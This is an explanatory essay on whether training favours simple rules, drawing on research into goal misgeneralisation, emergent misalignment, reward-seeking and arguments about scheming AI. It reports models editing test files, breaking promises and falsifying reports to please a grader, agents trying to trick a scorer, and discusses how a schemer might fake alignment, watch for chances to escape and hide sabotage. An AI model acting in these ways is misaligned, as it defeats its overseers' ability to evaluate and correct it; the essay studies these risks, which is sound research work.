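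In another game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

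Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". That description is longer than "open chests", at least in English. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because keys turn up more often than opened chests and so give more frequent signs of progress. This explanation is about how the agent learns, and it could hold even if the goal were more complicated.

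Their general account predicts that agents will learn stand-ins that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A stand-in may be easier because the agent succeeds at it more often, or because its features are simpler or "more favored by the inductive biases of the model". Anything the agent learned could be described as favored by its inductive biases, so that part of the account has the problem of trivial simplicity.

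### A narrow lesson that spreads

Betley and co-authors reported in 2025 that fine-tuning, or further training, on insecure computer code could make a safety-trained language model give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, called emergent misalignment, and later versions of it that use other kinds of bad advice.

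Suppose the fine-tuning data consist entirely of risky financial advice. The narrow rule "give harmful answers to questions about money" fits the data, and so does the broad rule "give harmful answers". As with the two mango rules, the narrow rule is the broad one plus a condition. A razor based on description length therefore predicts that the model will adopt the broad rule, and anyone could have made that prediction in advance.

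The evidence partly supports this. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and co-authors found in 2026 that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. Efficiency and stability, like the learning speeds in the coloured-digit experiment, show what a particular network learns easily, but they don't measure how long either rule is.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell over time. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under several such schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one learned the financial data better but also behaved better on general questions. A large difference would have suggested that training could end in a distinctly narrower solution. The largest difference was small, and it shrank as they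 tested on more questions, as one would expect if it were mostly noise. This convenient method therefore failed to find a narrow solution, though others might succeed. In most of their comparisons across models and data sets, misalignment also increased as the models learned the narrow data more thoroughly.

But the models didn't simply adopt the rule "give harmful answers" either. Zhang and colleagues call the misalignment broad but uneven, with harmlessness scores that could range from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also ran a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. Their fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its response to harmful questions was largely unchanged. A full description of what it learned would need several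 conditions that the broad rule doesn't include.

Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment without teaching a model to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people had posted to chemistry questions online. One set contained the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other contained the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. It is hard to see how good chemistry answers could teach a model to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may overwrite some of the model's earlier safety training. If so, part of the effect comes from forgetting, which would occur whether or not the model preferred simple rules.

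### Long answers and short ones

Rao and colleagues found that an unnoticed feature of the data can easily affect the result. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. During this process, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model judged the answers. The first round of risky advice greatly increased the rate of misaligned answers. About 40 examples of safe advice were enough to reduce it sharply, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect.

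A few good examples seemed to realign a model quickly and keep it aligned, largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that both misalignment and realignment of this kind are very sensitive to superficial features of the data.

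Several broad rules can fit the same training data. A learner trained on short, risky financial advice could conclude that it should give harmful answers, answer briefly, encourage risks, or write like a careless person. Description length gives a reason to expect the lesson to spread beyond finance, because each of these rules leaves out the condition about money. Predicting which lesson will spread requires comparing the rules' lengths with one another, in a description language that suits the model.

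The same difficulty affects what Betley and co-authors call "weird generalization", the wider pattern in which fine-tuning on narrow behaviour leads to broader behaviour. The razor favours some broader rule but doesn't specify which, so many different outcomes would count as confirming it.

A better prediction would probably have to start from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the original models as they read each test question. From this they could predict between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in how well the fine-tuned models behaved on different questions. Their method doesn't use any measure of simplicity, but it fits the earlier point that pretraining changes the relevant prior. (Explanations based on pretraining and on the characters that models learn to imitate are a separate subject.)

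### Hypotheses that a model writes down

The experiments so far infer a rule from behaviour. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) instead asked models to state their hypotheses, and fixed the measure of simplicity in advance. Each puzzle gives facts about a hierarchy of invented kinds of creature, such as wumpuses, and their properties. The puzzle generator hides some of the facts and adds observations that the hidden facts would explain. The model has to propose hypotheses that account for all the observations.

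Sun and Saparov score the answers in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it exactly matches the hidden facts, which are the simplest explanation. The third score, quality, compares how much work each hypothesis does:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hidden fact),

where a "use" is one appearance in the explanation of an observation. An answer that fails to explain everything scores zero.

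An example with real animals illustrates this. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy, and that all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times, so the average is 3. Suppose a model gets the first two right but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and then adds "all cats are hairy". Its five hypotheses are used ten times, an average of 2, so its quality is 2 divided by 3, or 0.67. The five hypotheses explain all the observations, but the three hidden facts would have been enough.

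With one hidden fact and the shallowest trees, every model scored above 80 percent on both kinds of accuracy. Puzzles with several hidden facts were harder, and adding one level to the tree lowered accuracy from above 80 percent to below 50 percent for every model except GPT-4o, even though the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. On the deepest trees, all the models still explained every observation in at least 20 percent of puzzles, but they very rarely found the simplest explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 on all three scores. On shallow trees, GPT-5.4 and o3 almost always explained the observations, but they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

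Some mistakes showed a lack of parsimony, as when the models ignored the tree and listed unnecessary hypotheses, or offered an observation as its own explanation. Others were plain errors, such as writing "all mammals are cats" when the answer was "all cats are mammals". A low score can therefore mean that a model doesn't favour simple explanations or that it can't find them. Finding the shortest hypothesis can be NP-hard, so part of the gap could remain even in a reasoner that put simplicity first.

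Solved examples and fine-tuning helped a little. When Sun and Saparov put eight solved puzzles of similar difficulty in the prompt, the models did better on the deeper trees, but eight easy ones made no significant difference. Fine-tuning a small model on the puzzles raised its rate of exact answers by 11 percentage points on the shallowest trees but only 1.5 on the deepest.

### Training and reasoning can lean different ways

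The puzzles in this benchmark test a model whose weights no longer change, which reads some text and writes a hypothesis in reply. A bias in training acts earlier, while gradient descent is still setting those weights, so the benchmark doesn't show that the predictive razor is false of language models.

The function a model learns can be simple without the explanations it writes being simple, and vice versa. Suppose gradient descent always found the simplest function that fits its data, and the data were explanations by long-winded people. The model would be long-winded too, because even the simplest accurate imitation of those people would be. Engineers can also train a model to write economical hypotheses, as Sun and Saparov did on a small scale, but the computation that produces those hypotheses might still be complicated.

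*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares what pretrained models can do with the same information when it is given in the prompt and when it is taught through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly when the information was in the prompt. Fine-tuned models sometimes failed at simple reversals. For example, a model trained on "Anna's teacher is Ben" might be unable to say whom Ben teaches. However, fine-tuned models handled some reversals that were part of a larger body of knowledge.

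A model's inferences from a text in its context are therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from fine-tuning on the same text. If a language model controlled the warehouse robot, the engineers could describe the robot's training to it and ask it for the simplest goal consistent with that training. The model might correctly answer "go north" but still drive the robot to the dock.

Another difficulty with asking a model about its own goal is that it may suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model had to choose between users' preferences and those of the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The model reasoned that it should choose the users' preferences because graders would reward that choice.

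### Pleasing the developer or the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether models learn to do what their developers intend or what the grader rewards. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers call the tendency to do what the grader rewards reward-seeking, and they say a model has it if its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

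To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of a model read that the grader prefers some feature f and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. Both then did the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't),

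where R is how often the model's work has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to set the two against each other. In early trials with documents about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They blame that model's training, but the result also suggests some caution about small gaps between parties.

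They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Most of the tests concerned style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training progressed, whether the grader conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

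In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

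Early in training, the belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise, and late in training it multiplied them by almost 70. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern.

Description length alone doesn't explain this change, because in any fixed language "do what the grader rewards" was as long at the end of training as at the beginning. The model may have become so familiar with graders that it needed fewer bits to point to the concept, as in Carlsmith's account of goals that build on existing concepts. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking the grader scores well in many different environments. They also observe that when a grader's judgment differs from what the developers intended, training pushes directly against the intended behaviour. In those cases reward-seeking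 fits the data better than the intended goal does, so the model may have adopted it without any preference for simpler goals.

The evidence is also limited because the trend comes from one training run, the tasks were mostly short, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. The researchers also had to revise the method many times before it gave reliable results.

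### Cheating on tests and liking what the grader likes

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their solutions. They could have learned a rule as narrow as "edit the test files" or as broad as "do whatever the grader rewards". The documents about coding style never mentioned the cheating, so a model that had learned only the narrow rule should have responded to them no more than it did before that training.

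The models appear to have learned something broader. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. As with bad financial advice, a narrow lesson spread, which a razor based on description length would predict. But it spread much further in gpt-oss-120b, whereas a prediction based only on the length of the two goals would be the same for both models. Part of the difference may arise because the documents described OpenAI's leadership, which is less relevant to a model from another company.

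Cheating also earned these models more reward than honest failure did. Their training therefore favoured satisfying the grader over doing the intended task, and no prior was needed to break a tie. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies a more extreme case, in which models grade their own answers and receive the grade as their reward. Giving nonsense full marks then earns more reward than honestly grading a good but imperfect answer, and the models did inflate their grades. This shows that training can find a strategy that earns more reward, but not which of two equally rewarded strategies a model would adopt.

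The same problem arises outside training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated a cyber evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The investigation found that the agents made sustained efforts to trick the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That doesn't isolate a prior, because the scorer determined what counted as success. An agent would have had a reason to study the scorer whether it wanted to complete its assignment, wanted a high score for its own sake, or wanted something else that a high score would help it get. To tell these motives apart, someone would have to change what the agents believed about the scorer while keeping everything else the same, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do with their paired copies.

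## Simplicity and counting arguments about scheming

Moving the dock exposes the warehouse robot that heads for the north wall. A schemer, which behaves well in training as a means to gaining power later, would be much harder to catch. It knows what its trainers want and does it, so moving the dock, or changing anything else, produces the same behaviour as in a system that shares the trainers' goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) concludes that the learner's inductive bias must determine which of the two systems training produces, and argues that the bias probably favours the schemer.

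### Hubinger's argument, step by step

Hubinger compares three kinds of AI system using an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God stands for the trainers and wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has God's own values. Martin Luther follows it because he cares about doing whatever it says. Blaise Pascal cares about something else but follows it because he expects punishment otherwise. Similarly, an AI system might have the trainers' goal built in, have a pointer to whatever the trainers want, or have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well because doing so serves that goal.

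Hubinger pictures each system as a model of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. He doubts that real systems divide so neatly but thinks the lessons will carry over. His argument then has these steps:

1. Once a system understands its training, a very wide range of long-term goals would motivate it to scheme, and therefore to perform well.
2. The three kinds of system need the same world model and the same planning procedure, so they differ in complexity only through their goals.
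3. Some goal that would motivate scheming is simpler than the trainers' goal, and simpler than any reliable pointer to it.
4. Among algorithms that perform equally well, training favours the simplest.
5. Training therefore favours a schemer.

The third premise is plausible because a schemer's goal can be as crude as "gold coins, over the long term". If the trainers want something more complicated, the other two systems need longer goals, but the schemer's goal stays the same length. The fourth premise is the predictive razor. Hubinger relies on it only for the case where training runs converge on roughly the same solution whatever happens early on, and he leans slightly towards thinking they do.

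The premises don't all use the same measure of simplicity. The first doesn't need one, since a wide range of goals might contain no short ones. The second and third rely on description length, the measure Hubinger uses. The fourth relies on whatever quantity training favours. Hubinger supports it with Mingard and co-authors' finding that gradient descent reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Volume and compressibility went together in the small networks described earlier, but those experiments can't show which of two goals has the shorter code, or whether the shorter one has the larger volume.

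Hubinger also gives a quicker version of the argument, which counts the systems of each kind. There is only one way to be Christ, several ways to be Luther, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, so it takes fewer bits to specify a Pascal without saying which one. This count measures the size of a set, but a large set can consist entirely of complicated members, as with the mango rules that had an upper limit.

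### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

An argument could avoid this problem by using one measure of simplicity throughout. Carlsmith mostly measures it in parameters. He accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, because more goals can lead to scheming, but he thinks the advantage may be tiny.

He starts with the number of parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them, or ten billion, for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out of that goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

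Carlsmith thinks even this is far too generous, because a schemer can't fake honesty without representing it. Both systems therefore need the concept and can differ only in the parameters they use to point to it, so his limit of 50 parameters applies again.

The third premise can also fail completely. The trainers might want something as simple as "get gold coins on the episode" (an episode is roughly the period over which training rewards the system's behaviour). Hubinger himself has suggested, with co-authors, that "minimise next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Carlsmith also questions the second premise, because the reasoning that leads from gold coins to good behaviour might need its own parameters.

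Whether 50 parameters matter depends on why training favours simplicity. A simpler algorithm might earn more reward because it frees parameters for other uses. Carlsmith finds this reason the most convincing, and if it is right, using 50 fewer parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. But training might also favour simple algorithms regardless of how well they perform. If it did so as strongly as the universal prior does, using 50 fewer parameters would give an algorithm an overwhelming advantage.

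Hubinger also describes the problem in bits. If we are "10 bits underwater", the odds against getting a system that isn't a schemer are about 1,000 to 1, and he thinks a fairly modest change to training might overcome them. If we are 10,000 bits underwater, engineers may have to redesign training completely. He says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth. Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits applies only to the goals, but it suggests that the lower figure is closer if premise two is right.

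The usual explanation of a simplicity bias also fits goals less well than beliefs. Hubinger thinks that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, which is why learners that share this prior predict well. Carlsmith points out that, unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match. A system might still extend its preference for simple beliefs to its goals, much as someone who thinks that no morality is objectively correct might prefer a simple one anyway. But the system's success at prediction wouldn't establish that it does this.

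### The hydrogen problem

A strong simplicity bias could give a system a goal unrelated to its training. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a system with a detailed model of the world. If training selects very hard for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce a system with that goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. In most stories about schemers, they have goals with some connection to their training, such as getting gold things for all time.

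A defender could say that whatever was prominent in training becomes simpler for the system to pursue, but this would make the competing goals simpler too, because both the reward and what the trainers asked for were prominent in training. The schemer's goal may then lose its advantage.

Strong selection for simplicity can also remove the motive for scheming. In the standard story, a schemer performs well so that training will leave its goal alone. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones however well the system performs, a system that wants gold coins can't protect that goal by scheming. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger answers that the system might still decide to perform well in case its goal turns out to be the favoured one. Carlsmith replies that a system has no reason to think its goal might be favoured if it can tell that the goal isn't the simplest.

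### The cost of pretending

A schemer also has to do reasoning that other systems can skip, and Carlsmith describes three kinds. The schemer must work out that performing well in training serves its goal. It must keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. And if it wants to undermine its trainers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, it must plan how to avoid getting caught.

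A schemer probably needs little computation to work out that it should perform well in training. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide to do what training rewards, it loses about 0.1 percent of the computation it could have spent on the task. On the generous estimate, its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if this saving mattered more than the lost computation. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", because a network might do the extra reasoning alongside other work or remember the conclusion from earlier.

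The comparison also assumes that a given percentage of computation matters roughly as much as the same percentage of parameters. That may be reasonable if both matter only through their effect on performance. But the result is different under other measures of simplicity. Levin's measure counts running time only through its logarithm, so adding ten steps to 10,000 adds log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. Shortening the goal by one bit would offset the extra reasoning about 700 times over. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the extra reasoning adds no complexity unless it needs extra code.

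Checking for a chance to escape could take much more effort. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps and control much of what people see. If the schemer checks too little, it may fall into a trap or miss its chance, and if it checks too much, its work suffers. Active sabotage is harder still. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act like any other employee, but one who sabotaged the work also had to avoid being caught. A schemer far more capable than its overseers might find all this easy, much as an adult can bluff children in a game.

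Hubinger agrees that speed counts against schemers and says it offers "some real hope", but he expects engineers to move away from fast algorithms because those algorithms predict badly. His evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained language models of different sizes to translate. The smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. Hubinger treats choosing the smallest such model as favouring speed, since a small network can do only limited computation.

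Carlsmith reports an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah that today's models don't fit their training data perfectly. Someone who equates simplicity with having few parameters could also read the same experiment as evidence that simplicity is a poor predictor. Hubinger can reply that a large network may run an algorithm with a short description, but then we can infer little from the network's size about how simple its learned algorithm is.

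Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He adds that other influences, such as how early engineers stop training, could easily matter more than either effect. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He gives simplicity little independent weight in this estimate.

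### Counting goals

Carlsmith finds the counting argument more persuasive. In its strict form, the argument is that a system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems of other kinds, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" form, in which there seem to be many ways for a system to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why training would avoid them.

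*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks both forms with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a learner fits its training data but predicts badly on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

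Belrose and Pope apply a counting argument to a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power 100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Training on 992 of the pairs leaves 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 assignments that fit the training data perfectly. The share of these that get even half of the remaining pairs right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet trained networks learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

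Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad assignments, which a defender might deny. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training therefore avoids bad solutions that exist close to good ones. Larger networks can represent more bad functions, but they usually generalise better than smaller ones.

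### Equal shares of what?

Belrose and Pope blame the failure on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "the system is a schemer" and "it isn't", each gets a probability of one half. If we instead list a million schemers' goals and one honest goal, the honest goal gets a probability of about one in a million.

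*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The problem has no answer until we specify how to choose the chord, and the essay argues that the same is true of a "random" goal.

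The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. This could help the counting argument if a system's goal explains its behaviour. We could then spread our probability evenly over goals without spreading it evenly over behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope reply that goals aren't fundamental. They think a trained system has many habits that different situations trigger, and that people describe those habits as a goal when that is a convenient summary.

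They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital planner that generates operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because that plan scores well. They see no reason for it to plot to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a fair warning against assuming that anything called an objective will produce cunning plans. But Hubinger and Carlsmith are asking about systems that make long-term plans and understand their own training, and the hospital planner does neither.

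### Counting programs instead of functions

Belrose and Pope's parallel shows that counting all functions equally gives absurd predictions. In the discussion of their essay, Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth defended a corrected argument, in which we count the algorithms or parameter settings that a learner could end up with and weight each by its probability under the learner's prior.

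The earlier example, in which a learner has seen six of eight inputs described by three yes-or-no features, shows how much this changes. If the label matched the first feature all six times, four labellings of the eight inputs fit, and only one of them continues the pattern on the two unseen inputs. If each of the four is equally likely, the learner generalises correctly a quarter of the time.

Now suppose that the learner's memory holds 20 bits, and that every setting of those bits is equally likely. One 5-bit instruction means "copy the first feature", and the machine ignores the other 15 bits. One 3-bit instruction means "look up the answer in the following table". The table takes up the next 8 bits, and the machine ignores the last 9. No other settings fit the data. The copying instruction therefore appears in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings, and each table in only 2⁹ = 512.

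| Prediction for the two unseen inputs | Share of labellings | Memory settings | Share of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the pattern | 25% | 33,280 | 96% |
| Breaks it in some way | 75% | 1,536 | 4% |

(The pattern gets 512 of its settings from the table that happens to continue it.) This learner favors short rules even though nobody designed it to, because each bit that a rule leaves unused doubles the number of settings that implement it. Counting settings equally is therefore the same as halving a rule's weight for every extra bit it uses.

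This also answers another parody in Belrose and Pope's essay, where they argue that overfitting could count as simple because an overfitting network could compute something trivial outside the training set, such as always answering zero. But the description also has to cover the training set. For the addition task, a program that adds is far shorter than a table of the 992 correct sums, which takes about 14,000 bits even without specifying which pairs the sums belong to.

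### Two statements of one argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to a later review of Belrose and Pope's essay, calls the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin". Specifications like "the goal is aardvarks" or "the goal is abacuses" far outnumber the one that says "the goal is helpfulness". The string "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and a system that read only the shorter string would have to take its goal from whatever came next in its memory. Leaving the goal open saves the bits needed to specify it, and the many ways to fill in those bits correspond to the many possible goals.

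Once goals are weighted by simplicity, the number of goals that would motivate scheming matters very little on its own. Suppose that 1,000 such goals each take 20 bits to describe, while the trainers' goal takes 8. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.9 percent. If each extra bit instead halves a goal's weight, the trainers' goal gets 2⁻⁸ and the schemers' goals together get 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, so the chance of a schemer is only about 20 percent. If one of the 1,000 goals takes 6 bits instead of 20, that chance rises to 81 percent.

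In the addition task, weighting by length clearly favoured the result that people wanted. With goals, it can favour schemers or non-schemers, depending on lengths that nobody has measured. So the corrected count avoids predicting that networks overfit, but the large number of goals that would motivate scheming is no longer enough to show that schemers are likely.

The parallel with overfitting has another weakness, which strengthens the case for expecting schemers. A table that breaks the pattern has to store its answers, so it gets longer as training examples are added. Byrnes observes that almost any goal is compatible with everything a schemer did in training, because the best way to achieve the goal is to give the right answers for now. More training data would therefore not make the schemer's description longer. Byrnes adds that the agents in CoinRun couldn't have schemed like this,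 so their good behaviour after a few coins were moved offers little reassurance about systems that could. He assumes a system that can already deceive and plan over the long term. Without that assumption, the schemer's description would also have to include those abilities.

Byrnes's equivalence holds for priors over strings of random bits. A real network's prior depends on its architecture and training, and nobody has counted the weight settings that make a large network a schemer. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that the exact measure hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure that doesn't build in specific information about them. The essay's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and points out that of the possible DNA strings that produce an animal as clever as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet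 selection produces legs easily.

The comparison with legs is a good reply to someone who thinks that friendly goals must stay rare after training, but it is less useful against the argument for scheming. Animals with legs do better than animals without them in many environments, whereas the argument for scheming assumes that schemers and honest systems do equally well in training. If they do, selection can't favor either one. If scheming lowers performance, that should be stated as a separate premise.

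Belrose and Pope also claim that what researchers know about neural networks counts against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions in which small changes in input cause only small changes in output, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. This argument also relies on a bias towards simplicity, measured by smoothness. The bias may not be strong enough to matter here, since any competent language model must also respond very differently to two instructions that differ only by the word "not". Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their case against equal counting can't support a figure that low, because it removes one reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect honest systems. The figure has to rest on the evidence about networks,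 which their essay covers only briefly.

### Arguments about the route

Carlsmith's report also contains arguments about the path training takes. In one, a system acquires a long-term goal early on because pursuing it earns good rewards. Later the system understands its training, realises that performing well will protect the goal, and starts to scheme. In another, the system understands its training before it has a goal that earns the highest reward, and turning it into a schemer is the easiest way for training to improve its performance.

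Hubinger gives a detailed version of the second story, for the case in which early accidents affect where training ends up. In this version, a system pursues gold coins but has an imperfect idea of what counts as one. It has also learned a lot about the world, including what its trainers want. Training could gradually build a pointer to what they want, but each slightly wrong pointer would reduce performance somewhat. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which usually works but fails if it sees a person first. Training could instead make the system care about gold coins forever. The system would then use its existing ability to plan and conclude that it should do exactly what the trainers want for now, so one small change would bring its performance up to the level of its understanding.

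This story requires the change to be small and to improve performance immediately, but the finished schemer could have a long description. Carlsmith questions whether training could produce a schemer through small steps that each improve performance. He also notes that before a system understands its training, training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. The story can also draw on counting, because one reason to think that some schemer is close to the system's current state in training is that so many goals would motivate scheming.

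### Dropping the razor

Without the predictive razor, Hubinger's simplicity argument loses its fourth premise. Even if its other premises are true, they show only that some simple goals motivate scheming, not that training tends to find those goals. The corrected counting argument also loses the weights it assigns to functions. Its defenders could go back to counting functions equally, which wrongly predicts overfitting, or they could estimate how much of a real network's parameter space corresponds to schemers.

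Carlsmith's hazy counting argument is weakened less, because it starts from the fact that we don't know what training favours. It is still a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a confident prediction. Good evidence about training's actual biases could outweigh it, whether that evidence points towards scheming or away from it. Carlsmith describes the argument as a move towards agnosticism.

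The case against schemers changes too. Training will penalise a schemer's extra reasoning if that reasoning lowers reward, whether or not learners favour simple or fast algorithms. But the claim that training favours the faster of two algorithms that perform equally well is about inductive bias, and it needs separate evidence. The arguments about the route training takes keep most of their force, since they depend on what a system learns first and which small changes improve its performance.

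## When a learner obeys the razor and still misses what was meant

Even if the predictive razor were true without exception, and a learner always adopted the shortest hypothesis that fits its data, it might not adopt the one its designers had in mind, because another could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for an AI system that watches a person and tries to learn what that person wants.

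### Splitting behaviour in two

Engineers call this task inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour. The usual methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A learner that assumed every choice reflected what people value would conclude that those digits change how much the goods are worth to them.

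Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person using two components. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. The planner p represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. Given a reward function, it returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair fits the person's behaviour if

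p(R) = π.

They assume the learner already knows π perfectly. A mushy mango could rule out one of the shopper's two rules, but no further choice by this person could rule out either of two pairs that fit, because both predict everything the person will ever do.

If any planner is allowed, every reward function fits, since the planner could ignore the reward and return π anyway. This matters for a system that acts on the person's behalf. By a theorem of Everitt and co-authors, whatever the system does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible. (Regret is the amount by which the result falls short of the best achievable.)

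### Cake and salad

Suppose a woman always takes cake when someone offers her cake or salad. Her friends say that she would be happier with salad but can't resist sweet things. In invented numbers, salad is worth 0.8 to her and cake 0.3, but her planner adds 0.6 to anything sweet before comparing. Cake then scores 0.9, so she takes it. This is the intended pair, the one that people who know her would endorse. At least four other pairs predict the same choice:

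| Pair | How the planner chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Adds 0.6 to sweet things, then takes the highest | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Intended, negated | Reverses the signs of the rewards, then does the same | −0.3 | −0.8 |
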